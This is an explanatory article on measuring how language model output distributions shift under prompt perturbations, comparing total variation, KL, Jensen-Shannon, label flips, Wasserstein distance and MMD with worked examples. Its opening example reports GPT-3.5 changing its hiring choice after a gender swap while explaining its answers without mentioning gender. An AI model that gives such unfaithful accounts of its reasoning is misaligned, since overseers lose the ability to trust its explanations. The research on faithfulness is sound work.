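# Choosing a distance between output distributions when measuring how language models react to changed inputs

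## What is compared when a changed prompt changes a model's output?

A large language model takes a text, the prompt, and assigns probabilities to what could follow it. To learn what a model reacts to, researchers often change the prompt in one respect, for example by rewording an instruction, inserting a word or removing a sentence, and look at how much the probabilities change. The change to the prompt is called a perturbation, and the size of the resulting change in the probabilities is the model's behavioral sensitivity to it. To quantify this sensitivity, a researcher has to choose a distance between the output distributions for the original and changed prompts. Several distances are in common use, and they can rank the same perturbations differently.

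In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and had excellent problem-solving skills. The model chose B in 74 of 100 answers. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left the rest of the question unchanged, it chose B in 30 of 100. The model explained its answers by citing age, traits and skills but never gender, which is why the example opens a paper about whether such explanations are faithful.

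The drop from 74% to 30% depends on how the responses were generated and counted. Matton and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with a randomness setting of 0.7 and a prompt that told the model to think step by step. When a response picked neither candidate, they discarded it and drew another, until they had 100 clear choices per question. The percentages therefore cover only responses that picked a candidate, and would not show whether the swap had also doubled the number of refusals.

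### From logits to text

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit, for how well it continues the text so far. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the randomness setting, called the temperature. At $T=1$ the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most probable tokens. Sampling draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. With either method, the program appends the token to the text and repeats the computation until it selects a token that ends the response.

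Temperature changes how sensitive a model appears. Suppose a prompt gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a perturbation reverses them. At $T=1$, 20 points of probability move. At $T=0.7$, the probabilities become roughly 0.64 and 0.36, so the same reversal moves 28 points. Under greedy decoding, all of the probability moves. The logits shift by the same amount in all three cases. Every comparison of outputs is made under some decoding setting, so two studies with different settings can report different sensitivities for the same model and prompts.

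### Next tokens, labels and whole responses

A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs for a given input. Researchers choose what counts as a possible output, and published work uses three definitions.

The most detailed option is to compare next-token distributions, which give a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for 25 models with public weights. They presented the same text as the model's own earlier message, a user's message or a system message, changing only the role marker, and compared the next-token predictions along the text. For comparison, they kept the text in the user's role and changed one ordinary word in a sentence before it. In models that could recognize their own messages, the one-word change moved the predictions a median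 of 8% as far as switching the text from the model's own message to a user's message did. In models that neither recognized their messages nor marked them internally, the figure was 81%. Comparing next-token distributions can also detect changes that don't show up in the answers. On questions unrelated to who wrote the message, accuracy stayed the same while the distribution shifted.

A coarser choice is to compare only a few answer labels, such as "A" and "B" in the nursing question. This ignores everything else about the response, including its reasoning and tone.

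The third choice is the distribution over whole responses. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that nobody can write this distribution down. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. In practice, researchers therefore sample responses, but theorists can still define distances between the full distributions. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) does so with a sum over every complete response, though it compares two settings of a model's parameters rather than two prompts.

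Sampling leaves a second difficulty, which is that differently worded outputs can mean the same thing. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". If a perturbation moved all the probability from one to the other, comparing the strings would show the largest possible change, even though a doctor would see no difference. Matton and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping whole responses by the candidate chosen, so their percentages are label probabilities estimated from samples. These estimates vary between samples, so two batches of 100 answers to the first nursing question, with nothing changed, would typically differ by about five points. This average difference is the noise floor, and the observed 44 points are far above it.

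### Reading label probabilities off the first token

A researcher who can see token probabilities can end the prompt with a cue such as "Answer:" and read off how probable each label is as the next token. This needs one pass through the model instead of a hundred sampled responses. The researcher still has to decide which tokens count toward each label and what to do with the probability assigned to all other tokens.

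One label often has several spellings, such as with and without a leading space. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 open models rate symptoms on a four-point scale from interview transcripts. For each option, Lin added up the probabilities of these two versions, then rescaled the four totals to sum to one. Lin notes that under this rule an option with two spellings at 0.25 each beats an option with one spelling at 0.40, although greedy decoding would choose the second. Where the answer was a total from 0 to 24, the intended rule counted "1" only to the extent that no further digit followed, because the model might be starting to write "12".

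Other researchers pick one spelling and ignore the rest. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space in front is token 423. Which one is the natural continuation depends on whether the prompt ends right after the colon or with an extra space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models and found accuracy differences of up to 11%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, changing only the convention changed whether Llama 3.1 70B Instruct or Qwen 2.5 72B came first. If a study of prompt sensitivity lets this space vary between its prompts, part of the sensitivity it measures is due to the space.

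A label can also span several tokens. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), the label "SUPPORTS" consists of "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and its probability is the product of the three tokens' conditional probabilities. Many other words also begin with "S", so the most likely first token can belong to one label while the other label is more likely as a whole. The paper reports that this is rare and records both the most likely first token and the most likely complete label. *JET* (2026) drops option letters and scores the full text of each candidate answer.

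The model also puts some probability on tokens outside the label set. Some of this probability may be on other wordings of the right answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) noted in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even where they mean the same thing. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that if the outside probability is smaller than the gap between the two most probable answers, redistributing it among the answers cannot change which one is most probable. Redistributing it can still change the distance between two distributions, which is what a sensitivity study usually reports.

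Researchers commonly drop the probability on other tokens and rescale the label probabilities to sum to one. This can hide a large change. Suppose the original prompt gives A 0.60, B 0.20 and other tokens 0.20, while the perturbed prompt gives A 0.06, B 0.02 and other tokens 0.92. After rescaling, both prompts give A 75% and B 25%. Rescaling can also exaggerate a small change. If A and B have probabilities of 0.012 and 0.008 and then swap, rescaling turns a shift of 0.004 into one of 0.20. Lin's remedy is to report the labels' total probability before rescaling, called the "option mass", alongside the result.

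*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) shows how much rescaling first-token probabilities matters on real data. It computes calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from both raw and rescaled probabilities. Over 125 combinations of small open model, dataset and prompt variant, the two versions differed by 0.149 on average. In the worst case, the error was 0.891 raw and 0.066 rescaled. Part of the average difference came from a mismatch in the paper's own scoring rules, and without that mismatch it was 0.114.

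Many commercial interfaces return log-probs (the logarithms of token probabilities) for only the top few tokens. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses the top 20. It discards tokens that are not valid options, gives each missing option a capped, equal share of the probability outside the top 20, and rescales. If an option falls out of the top 20 after a perturbation, its new value is the researcher's estimate. The estimate may be reasonable, but the measured change depends on it.

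### Why the first token and the written answer disagree

Comparing first-token probabilities assumes that the model is about to state its answer, but chat models frequently open with "Sure" or decline to answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the label with the highest first-token probability to the answer the model then wrote, which a trained classifier identified. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two differed on up to 66.2% of opinion-survey questions and on 51.4% of MMLU questions. Disagreement on MMLU was lower for larger and differently trained models, at 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and between 9.0% and 15.1% for three models from Mistral.

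The same study shows how this affects measured sensitivity. Wang and colleagues asked each opinion question ten times with the options shuffled and used entropy, which is zero when all ten answers agree, to measure how much the answers varied. Five of the six models varied less in their written answers than in their first-token answers. For Llama2-7b-Chat under the loosest instructions, entropy was 1.19 for first-token answers and 0.41 for written ones. Some of that model's consistency in writing may come from refusals, since it refused about half the questions and a refusal looks much the same in any order. Still, first-token results alone would have made it seem far more sensitive to option order than its users would find it.

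These models are from 2023, but the problem persists in newer ones. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, found that the most probable first token of Llama-3.1-8B was a valid label in only 9.5% of MMLU cases. They also describe a subtler failure, in which a response begins "A possible answer could be C" and the evaluator counts the opening "A" as a vote for option A. Their fix is to begin the model's response with a phrase announcing the answer and read the probabilities after that phrase. This raised the share of valid first tokens to 99.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 41.2% for Phi-4-14B.

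Prefilling is limited because it measures the answer a model gives when it has to answer immediately. In the nursing example, the model reasoned before choosing. Karmakar and Chatterjee note that neither raw nor rescaled first-token probabilities give the probability of the answer a model reaches after such reasoning. Answering immediately and answering after reasoning are different behaviors, and a perturbation can affect one without affecting the other.

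Sampling alone produces disagreement, even when the labels are read perfectly. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of how evaluations detect misgendering, formally relates the minimum disagreement between probability-based and generated answers to how strongly the most likely next token dominates. In the nursing example, predicting "B" for the first version of the question will be wrong for about 26% of single responses.

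### Teacher forcing and free generation

Comparing next-token distributions beyond the first token requires some response text to come before them. In free generation, the model writes a separate response to each prompt. Once the two responses differ by a word, a comparison at the twentieth token mixes the effect of the prompt with the effect of the nineteen tokens before it.

Teacher forcing removes the mixture by scoring both versions on the same fixed text. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes it, the researcher appends a prepared answer to the question and runs the model once on the combined text. This run gives the predictions for every position in the answer, and none of them depends on what the model would have written itself.

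Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, changed models' weights, mostly by compressing them, and kept the inputs fixed, but the same procedure works for a changed prompt. The original model writes a response by greedy decoding, or the researcher takes an existing text. The original and changed models then both score that text, so the preceding output is the same for both at each position. Felicio kept the original model's 64 most probable tokens and grouped the rest together; distances over the full vocabulary were larger by a median of 0.3% or less. This approximation is worth checking for changed prompts, because a reworded question may make a token from far down the original list more probable.

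Teacher forcing does not measure how a changed token affects the text generated after it. Suppose a response opens with "Yes" at probability 0.52 and "No" at 0.48, and a perturbation of the prompt reverses the two. Under greedy decoding, the user gets the opposite answer, followed by a paragraph of reasons supporting it. Under teacher forcing on the original text, the first position shows a shift of 0.04, and later positions may show almost none, because after "Yes, because" the model continues in much the same way under both prompts. Felicio separates three stages: the distribution moves, some of the top tokens change, and the changed tokens lead to different answers as generation continues. Teacher forcing measures the first two. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) gives a corresponding warning about training, that a good teacher-forced fit does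 not by itself imply good generated output.

### A definition that leaves the distance open

Rauba and colleagues offer a general definition of sensitivity. They treat a system $\mathcal{S}$ as something that turns an input $x$ into a distribution over outputs. Its sensitivity to a perturbation $\Delta_x$ is then

$$d\big(\mathcal{S}(x),\ \mathcal{S}(\Delta_x(x))\big),$$

where $d$ is a non-negative measure of discrepancy between the two output distributions. The only property the definition names is that $d$ is never negative. It does not ask that $d$ give the same value in both directions, that it have an upper limit, or that it take any account of what the outputs mean. Rauba and colleagues go on to use Jensen-Shannon divergence, on similarity scores between sampled responses. Matton and colleagues use KL divergence on answer choices, and remark in an appendix that Wasserstein distance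 would also fit their definition.

Most published results use one of five candidates for $d$. The simplest is the label flip, a change in the most probable answer, as in the nursing question. Researchers count flips over many cases to get a flip rate. Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the largest change in the probability of any event. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two distributions, taken under the first, so it depends on their order and can be infinite. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) averages the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint, so it is symmetric and at most ln 2, about 0.69. Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The researcher has to supply a ground metric, which sets the distance between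 each pair of outputs. With a metric based on meaning, the two radiation sentences would be close together, so shifting probability from one to the other would add little to the Wasserstein distance.

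## What does each distance measure?

Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, reviewed ten ways to measure how far apart two probability distributions are, and advised checking whether a measure has an interpretation that applies to the problem. The five measures common in research on language models have quite different interpretations and give different values for the same change. In the nursing question, the original distribution $p$ gave candidate A 0.26 and candidate B 0.74. After the gender swap, the distribution $q$ gave A 0.70 and B 0.30.

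| Measure | Value for the nursing question | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.44 | 0 to 1 |
| KL divergence, changed prompt first | 0.42 nats | 0 to infinity |
| KL divergence, original prompt first | 0.41 nats | 0 to infinity |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.10 nats | 0 to 0.69 nats |
| Label flip | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Wasserstein distance, with a cost of 1 between A and B | 0.44 | 0 to 1 |

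A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. The values 0.44 and 0.42 are close only by coincidence.

All of these values treat "A" and "B" as the possible outputs, but a researcher could also group the same responses by the gender of the chosen candidate. The model chose the woman 74% of the time before the swap and, as Matton and colleagues point out, 70% of the time after it. Grouped by gender, TV is 0.04, KL is 0.004 nats and the top answer stays the same. Both sets of values are correct. Each letter keeps the same age and personal traits when the genders are swapped, so the large distance between the letter distributions means that the swap changed which set of traits the model chose more often. The distance is small when responses are grouped by gender because the model's preference for the woman hardly depended on which traits she had. A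 researcher therefore has to decide what counts as an output before using any of the distances below.

### Total variation

In symbols, total variation is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y)-q(y)| = \max_E |p(E)-q(E)|$$

The sum counts probability that moves between outputs twice, once at the output that loses it and once at the output that gains it, so we multiply by one half. Gibbs and Su note that some authors leave out the half, which gives values of up to 2. In the second expression, the event $E$ can be any set of outputs.

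With a large vocabulary, the event whose probability changes most usually contains many tokens. Suppose a perturbation moves a model from an even spread over 1,000 tokens to an even spread over 1,000 others. No single token's probability changes by more than 0.001, but TV is 1. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares models' predictions with simple rules that predict the next token from how often it followed similar text in the training data. Nguyen considered using the largest difference in any one token's probability as the distance. This often gave slightly better results for well-trained models, but it is small whenever both distributions are spread thinly, so Nguyen used TV.

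TV also limits how much an average score can change. Suppose a recruiter scores each response from 0 to 10 based only on which candidate the model chose. The gender swap can then change the average score by at most 4.4 points, which happens when B gets 10 points and A gets none. If the score also depends on the response's wording, the average could change by more, because the TV between whole responses is at least as large as the TV between the labels taken from them.

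TV also measures how easily someone could detect the perturbation from a single output. Suppose a researcher flips a coin to choose one of the two prompts, runs the model once, and shows the answer to a guesser who knows both distributions. The guesser does best by naming the prompt that makes the answer more probable, and is right with probability $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. In the nursing question, the guesser says "original" on seeing B and "swapped" on seeing A, and is right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

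Gibbs and Su also describe TV in terms of pairs. If we pair each response to one prompt with a response to the other so that as many pairs as possible are identical, TV is the share of pairs that still differ. For the nursing question, 56 of every 100 pairs would be identical and 44 would differ.

TV depends on how much probability moves, regardless of which outputs gain or lose it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to it for this reason in *Attributing Response to Context*. They remove one sentence at a time from a document to find which sentences a model's response depends on. Their example has three possible tokens with probabilities of 0.52, 0.43 and 0.05. If the third token loses its 0.05 to the second, the first is still the most probable. If the first token loses 0.05 to the second, the second overtakes it by 0.48 to 0.47, and greedy decoding produces a different token. TV is 0.05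 in both cases. How serious this is depends on the decoding setting. With sampling at a temperature of 1, either change alters about one output in twenty.

### KL divergence

With the changed prompt first, KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The ratio $q(y)/p(y)$ is the strength of the evidence that output $y$ gives for the changed prompt over the original. KL is the average logarithm of this ratio over outputs from the changed prompt. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the measure for telling two statistical populations apart, and it is also called "information for discrimination".

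KL describes how fast evidence builds up over many answers, whereas TV describes how well a guesser does with one. In the nursing question, an answer of A multiplies the odds in favor of the swapped version by 2.7, and an answer of B divides them by 2.5. The average log-ratio is 0.42, so a typical answer to the swapped question multiplies the odds by about 1.5. KL adds up over independent outputs, so ten answers provide 4.2 nats on average, which would take a guesser from even odds to about 68 to 1.

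The order of the two distributions can greatly affect KL, though it barely does in the example above. Suppose the original prompt gives two answers equal probability, and a perturbation changes the probabilities to 0.999 and 0.001. KL is 2.76 nats with the original prompt first and 0.69 nats with the changed prompt first. In general, KL with the original prompt first is large when a perturbation suppresses an output the model used to produce. With the changed prompt first, it is large when the model starts to produce something it almost never produced before. Matton and colleagues put the changed prompt first and average over the alternative values of whatever they are changing, such as different ages for a candidate.

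Li, Chen and colleagues argue that there is no principled reason to prefer one order when ranking sentences by influence, and that the ranking can depend on the order. That seems right if the only question is how much a sentence matters. But a researcher who wants to know whether a perturbation brings out new behavior has a reason to put the changed prompt first. Adding the divergences in both orders gives the Jeffreys divergence, which is 0.83 nats for the nursing question. It doesn't depend on the order, but it still has no upper limit.

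KL is infinite if an output has some probability under the first distribution and none under the second. The softmax function never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so KL between two complete next-token distributions is finite in principle. But zeros appear when researchers count sampled answers, when an interface returns only the top few tokens, or when a computer rounds a tiny probability to zero. If all 100 answers to the swapped nursing question had been A, KL with the original distribution first would have been infinite, even if the true probability of B was 1%.

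The usual remedy is smoothing, adding a small constant to every count or probability. The result then depends on the constant. In the case of 100 answers of A, adding 1 to each count gives a KL of 2.8 nats, while adding 0.01 gives 6.2. TV hardly changes, at 0.73 and 0.74. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) measured how small game-playing agents in a grid maze changed their behavior when objects suddenly swapped places. They avoided KL partly because it needed a smoothing constant, which they described as arbitrary. KL generally gave similar results but with more variance, because it is very sensitive to outcomes that have little probability under one of the distributions.

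In a related case, the rules in Timothy Nguyen's study gave zero probability to most tokens, so KL would have been finite only with the rule's prediction as the first argument. Nguyen also wanted to average over many tokens, and a few extreme cases can dominate the average if the measure has no upper limit.

KL also depends on how a change is spread over the outputs. Gibbs and Su compare two distributions against a uniform distribution over ten outcomes. The first gives one outcome a probability of 0.6 and four others 0.1 each, and the second gives five outcomes 0.2 each. Both have a TV of 0.5 from the uniform distribution, but KL is 1.08 nats for the first and 0.69 for the second.

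KL can be small even when a rare output becomes much more likely. If a perturbation raises the chance of a harmful response from one in a million to one in a thousand, KL with the changed prompt first is only about 0.006 nats. The log-ratio for that response is large, but KL weights it by the response's new probability, which is only one in a thousand. A researcher who cares about a particular rare output should report its probability directly.

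### Jensen-Shannon divergence

With $m = (p+q)/2$ as the midpoint, Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

In the nursing question, the midpoint distribution gives A a probability of 0.48 and B 0.52. The original distribution is 0.102 nats from the midpoint and the new one is 0.099 nats from it, so the average distance is 0.10 nats.

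Jianhua Lin's *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy* (1991) introduced a family of such measures that, unlike KL, are always finite, no matter which outputs have zero probability. Every output has at least half as much probability under $m$ as under $p$, so no ratio in the formula can exceed 2, and JS can't exceed ln 2, or one bit. It reaches that value only when the two distributions have no outputs in common. Lin also derived bounds that connect JS to TV and to the probability of misclassification, which is how often the guesser in the coin-flip game is wrong.

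The same game also helps interpret JS. *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) writes JS as the entropy of the midpoint minus the average entropy of $p$ and $q$, where entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is. In the game, the midpoint is the distribution of answers for someone who doesn't know how the coin landed. JS is therefore how much knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average. It is also the average amount of information that one answer gives about the prompt. The coin flip contains one bit of information, and a single answer to the nursing question reveals 0.14 bits of it on average.

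JS is symmetric, but it isn't a metric because it violates the triangle inequality, which requires that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Suppose three prompts give answer A probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. JS is 0.22 nats between the first and second prompts and 0.22 between the second and third, which together are less than the 0.69 between the first and third. Taking square roots fixes this because the two steps become 0.46 each, which together exceed the direct distance of 0.83. Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, introduced a bounded metric that equals this square root up to a constant factor. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) also shows that the square root is a metric, and notes that JS is not one when there are two or more possible outputs.

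The difference is harmless for a single pair of prompts, but it matters to a researcher who clusters prompts by their effects, or who wants an upper bound on the total effect of a series of small edits by adding up their individual effects. It also matters when reading published values, because "Jensen-Shannon distance" usually means the square root of the divergence. For the nursing question, the square root is 0.32.

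Rabinowitz and colleagues chose JS because it is symmetric and stable. Li, Chen and colleagues chose it because its upper limit makes values from different layers of a model comparable. Their three-token example, however, is a worse problem for JS than for TV. JS is 0.018 nats when the third token's probability falls from 0.05 to zero and the chosen word stays the same, but only 0.0013 nats when the chosen word changes. JS is about 14 times larger for the change that greedy decoding would not show, because it still depends on probability ratios, and a fall to zero makes the ratio extreme.

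### Label flips

A label flip has only two possible values:

$$\mathrm{flip}(p,q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \arg\max p \neq \arg\max q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\arg\max$ stands for the output with the highest probability. Over many questions, the flip rate is the share of answers that would change for someone who always takes the most probable answer. Timothy Nguyen reported how often the most probable outputs agree, alongside TV, because TV is harder to interpret. A model trained on simple children's stories had the same most probable token as the best-fitting rule in 79% of predictions.

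This simple measure ignores everything except which answer is most probable. In a two-answer question, a perturbation that lowers the probability of B from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip, but one that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.51 doesn't, even though the model has gone from near certainty to almost even odds.

In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct, an open model, 500 questions about official languages. They put false statements before the questions, such as a claim that Brazil's official language is French. In some cases, the false answer became much more probable but still wasn't the most probable one. A flip count would record no effect in those cases.

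Agreement on the top token can also be too easy to achieve. Timothy Nguyen points out that a set of rules could match the model's top token every time if it contained one rule per token, each predicting that token with certainty. Such a rule would still describe the model poorly. If the model divides its probability evenly between $n$ tokens, a rule that is certain of one of them is at a TV of $(n-1)/n$ from the model, which is at least 0.5 for two or more tokens.

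Flip rates are easy to confuse with another measure, in which the researcher samples one response to each prompt and counts how often the two differ. For the nursing question, they would differ 60% of the time. But two responses to the original question would differ 38% of the time, because the model doesn't always choose B. That 38% is the noise floor, and a paper that reports "changed answers" under sampling has to state it. Flips computed from exact probabilities have no such noise floor, except when two answers are so nearly tied that small numerical differences decide which ranks first.

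### Wasserstein distance

The previous four measures treat any two different outputs as equally different, so renaming the outputs in the same way in both distributions would not change their values. TV and JS reach their maximum whenever the two distributions have no outputs in common, whether the model has gone from one wording to a paraphrase or from an answer to a refusal.

Wasserstein distance takes account of how different the outputs are, through the ground metric $c(x,y)$, which sets the cost of moving one unit of probability from output $x$ to output $y$. A transport plan $\gamma$ specifies how much probability moves between each pair of outputs so that $p$ becomes $q$. The distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

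$$W(p,q) = \min_{\gamma}\sum_{x,y}\gamma(x,y)\,c(x,y)$$

In *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval*, Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000) used the same idea to compare images. As the name suggests, one distribution can be pictured as piles of earth and the other as holes, and the distance is the least work needed to fill the holes. It ranges from 0 to the largest cost between any two outputs.

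If the ground metric puts every pair of different outputs at distance 1, the optimal plan leaves as much probability in place as possible. The rest moves a distance of 1, so the total, probability times distance, is the amount of probability that moves, which is TV. This is why both measures give 0.44 for the nursing question. That question has only two answers, so there is only one distance to set, and a different ground metric would only rescale the result.

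With more than two outputs, the ground metric can change which perturbation looks larger. Suppose a model rates a film from 1 to 5, and two perturbations each move 0.3 of the probability away from a rating of 4.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 moves from 4 to 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 moves from 4 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

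Both perturbations have a TV of 0.3, a KL of 0.37 nats with the changed prompt first, and a JS of 0.08 nats, and both change the most probable rating. If the ground metric is the number of points between two ratings, the Wasserstein distance is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 points for the first perturbation and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points for the second. A reader of the ratings would probably also consider the second change larger, since some glowing reviews have become terrible ones.

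On a numerical scale like this one, Wasserstein distance can be computed without searching for the plan that moves probability the least total distance. Gibbs and Su give a formula that sums the absolute differences between the two distributions' cumulative probabilities, which are the chances of a rating of 1, of 2 or less, and so on. Moving 0.3 from 4 to 1 raises the chances of "1", "2 or less" and "3 or less" by 0.3 each, so the distance is 0.9.

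In this example the distances equal the changes in the mean, because all the probability moves in one direction. If a perturbation moved 0.1 of the probability from 3 to 2 and another 0.1 from 3 to 4, the mean would stay the same but the Wasserstein distance would be 0.2. Gibbs and Su show that Wasserstein distance limits how much the average of a score can change, provided the score differs between any two outputs by no more than the distance between them. TV gives a similar limit for any score within a fixed range, even if the score changes abruptly between nearby outputs.

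Wasserstein distance, like the others, doesn't show which way the model moved. Nguyen, Du and colleagues wanted to know whether a text pushes a model toward a particular answer, so they measured how much adding the text reduced the distance to that answer. They call this reduction the targeted persuasion score. In the film example, with 5 as the target and distance measured in rating points, the first perturbation scores +0.3 and the second −0.9. Their main criticism of an earlier persuasion score, which used KL, was that it couldn't distinguish movement toward the target from movement away from it.

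### Where does the ground metric come from?

For ratings, the number of points between two answers is an obvious measure of distance. Words have no equivalent, which is the main objection to Wasserstein distance in research on language models. Li, Chen and colleagues point out that Qwen2-7B-Instruct has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens with no standard distance between them, and argue that any choice of distance adds an assumption unrelated to the model's probabilities.

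Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one string into another. Changing "Paris" to "Party" takes two letter edits and changing it to "Lyon" takes five, so for a question about French cities, the irrelevant word "Party" would be closer to "Paris" than "Lyon" is. If the researcher counts whole tokens instead of letters, replacing any token with another is one edit, and the result also depends on how the tokenizer splits words.

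The second candidate compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or texts. The cost is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. *Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models* (2026) argues for this kind of cost on the grounds that tokens with similar roles tend to have similar embeddings. It uses distances between the model's own token embeddings to decide which improbable tokens to exclude when sampling. Li, Chen and colleagues reply that a token's meaning depends on its context, while a fixed table gives it the same embedding everywhere. Swapping words with nearby embeddings can also change a factual claim. "Paris" and "Lyon" have similar roles in a sentence, so moving probability between them might have a low cost even when one is the right answer and the other is wrong.

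Limited evidence suggests that embedding costs behave as intended. Nguyen, Du and colleagues asked a model which of four dictionary senses a word had, after showing it a sentence that used the word in one of them. For "run", the model began with 93% of its probability on moving fast on foot. With embedding costs, a sentence that moved the model to a similar sense received a lower persuasion score than one that moved it to a distant sense. Across 100 words, the correlation between the distance between two senses and the reduction in the score was −0.96. But the formula for the score includes those distances, so we should expect a strong correlation. It doesn't show that people would judge the senses to be as far apart as the embeddings do.

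Transport distance is also slow to compute. With 152,000 tokens, a table of the distances between every pair has about 23 billion entries, and the time to find the exact optimal transport plan grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Faster options are to approximate the plan or to use only the few hundred most probable tokens. Li, Chen and colleagues object that both add settings that can change the ranking of sentences, and that both are still far slower than JS, which needs only one pass through the vocabulary.

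Comparing whole responses raises the same problem. *SOL* (2026), which proposes a way to compare collections of texts, notes that token sequences have "no natural semantic ground metric". It represents each text by a language model's hidden states, the internal vectors the model computes at each token, and measures distances between those. Hidden states take context into account, which avoids one of the objections to fixed embeddings, but the distances still depend on which model is used.

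These are good reasons not to use Wasserstein distance on raw next-token distributions without a clear idea of what the distances between tokens represent. They are weaker as reasons to prefer TV, KL or JS, because those measures also assume something about similarity. They treat "Paris" with a leading space and "Paris" without one as being as different as "Paris" and "Party". Researchers who add up the probabilities of several spellings before computing TV are in effect using a simple and often sensible ground metric, which sets the distance between those spellings to 0 and every other distance to 1.

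The objection also has little force when the outputs lie on an ordered scale, such as star ratings, symptom scores, ages or prices, because people already use the differences between those values. The researcher still has to decide how far apart the ratings are and how far a refusal is from a rating. The order of the ratings doesn't settle their spacing, since a change from 4 to 5 might matter less than a change from 2 to 3 if 3 is the passing mark. Nguyen, Du and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 9 and divided each difference by 9, so that the largest was 1. They counted any answer that was not a rating as a difference of zero. Under that rule, a text that made the model refuse to rate the film would get the same score as one that moved every rating to the target.

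### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a relative of Wasserstein distance that uses similarities in place of costs. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) presents a general form that covers several distances. Take a family of scoring functions, find the one whose average differs most between the two distributions, and report the difference. If the family contains a function for every event, worth 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the result is TV. If it contains the functions that change no faster than the ground metric allows, the result is Wasserstein distance. For MMD, a kernel $k(x,y)$, which gives the similarity of two outputs, determines the family. The result has a simple formula:

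$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(p,q) = \sum_{x,y}\big(p(x)-q(x)\big)\,k(x,y)\,\big(p(y)-q(y)\big)$$

If the kernel is 1 for identical outputs and 0 for all others, MMD is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities, which is 0.62 for the nursing question. With any other kernel, MMD also depends on how similar the researcher considers different outputs. In the common Gaussian kernel, similarity falls with distance at a rate set by a parameter called the bandwidth. In the film example, with a bandwidth of 1 point, the MMD for the move from 4 to 1 is 1.6 times the MMD for the move from 4 to 5. With a bandwidth of 5 points, the ratio is 2.9, close to the Wasserstein ratio of 3.

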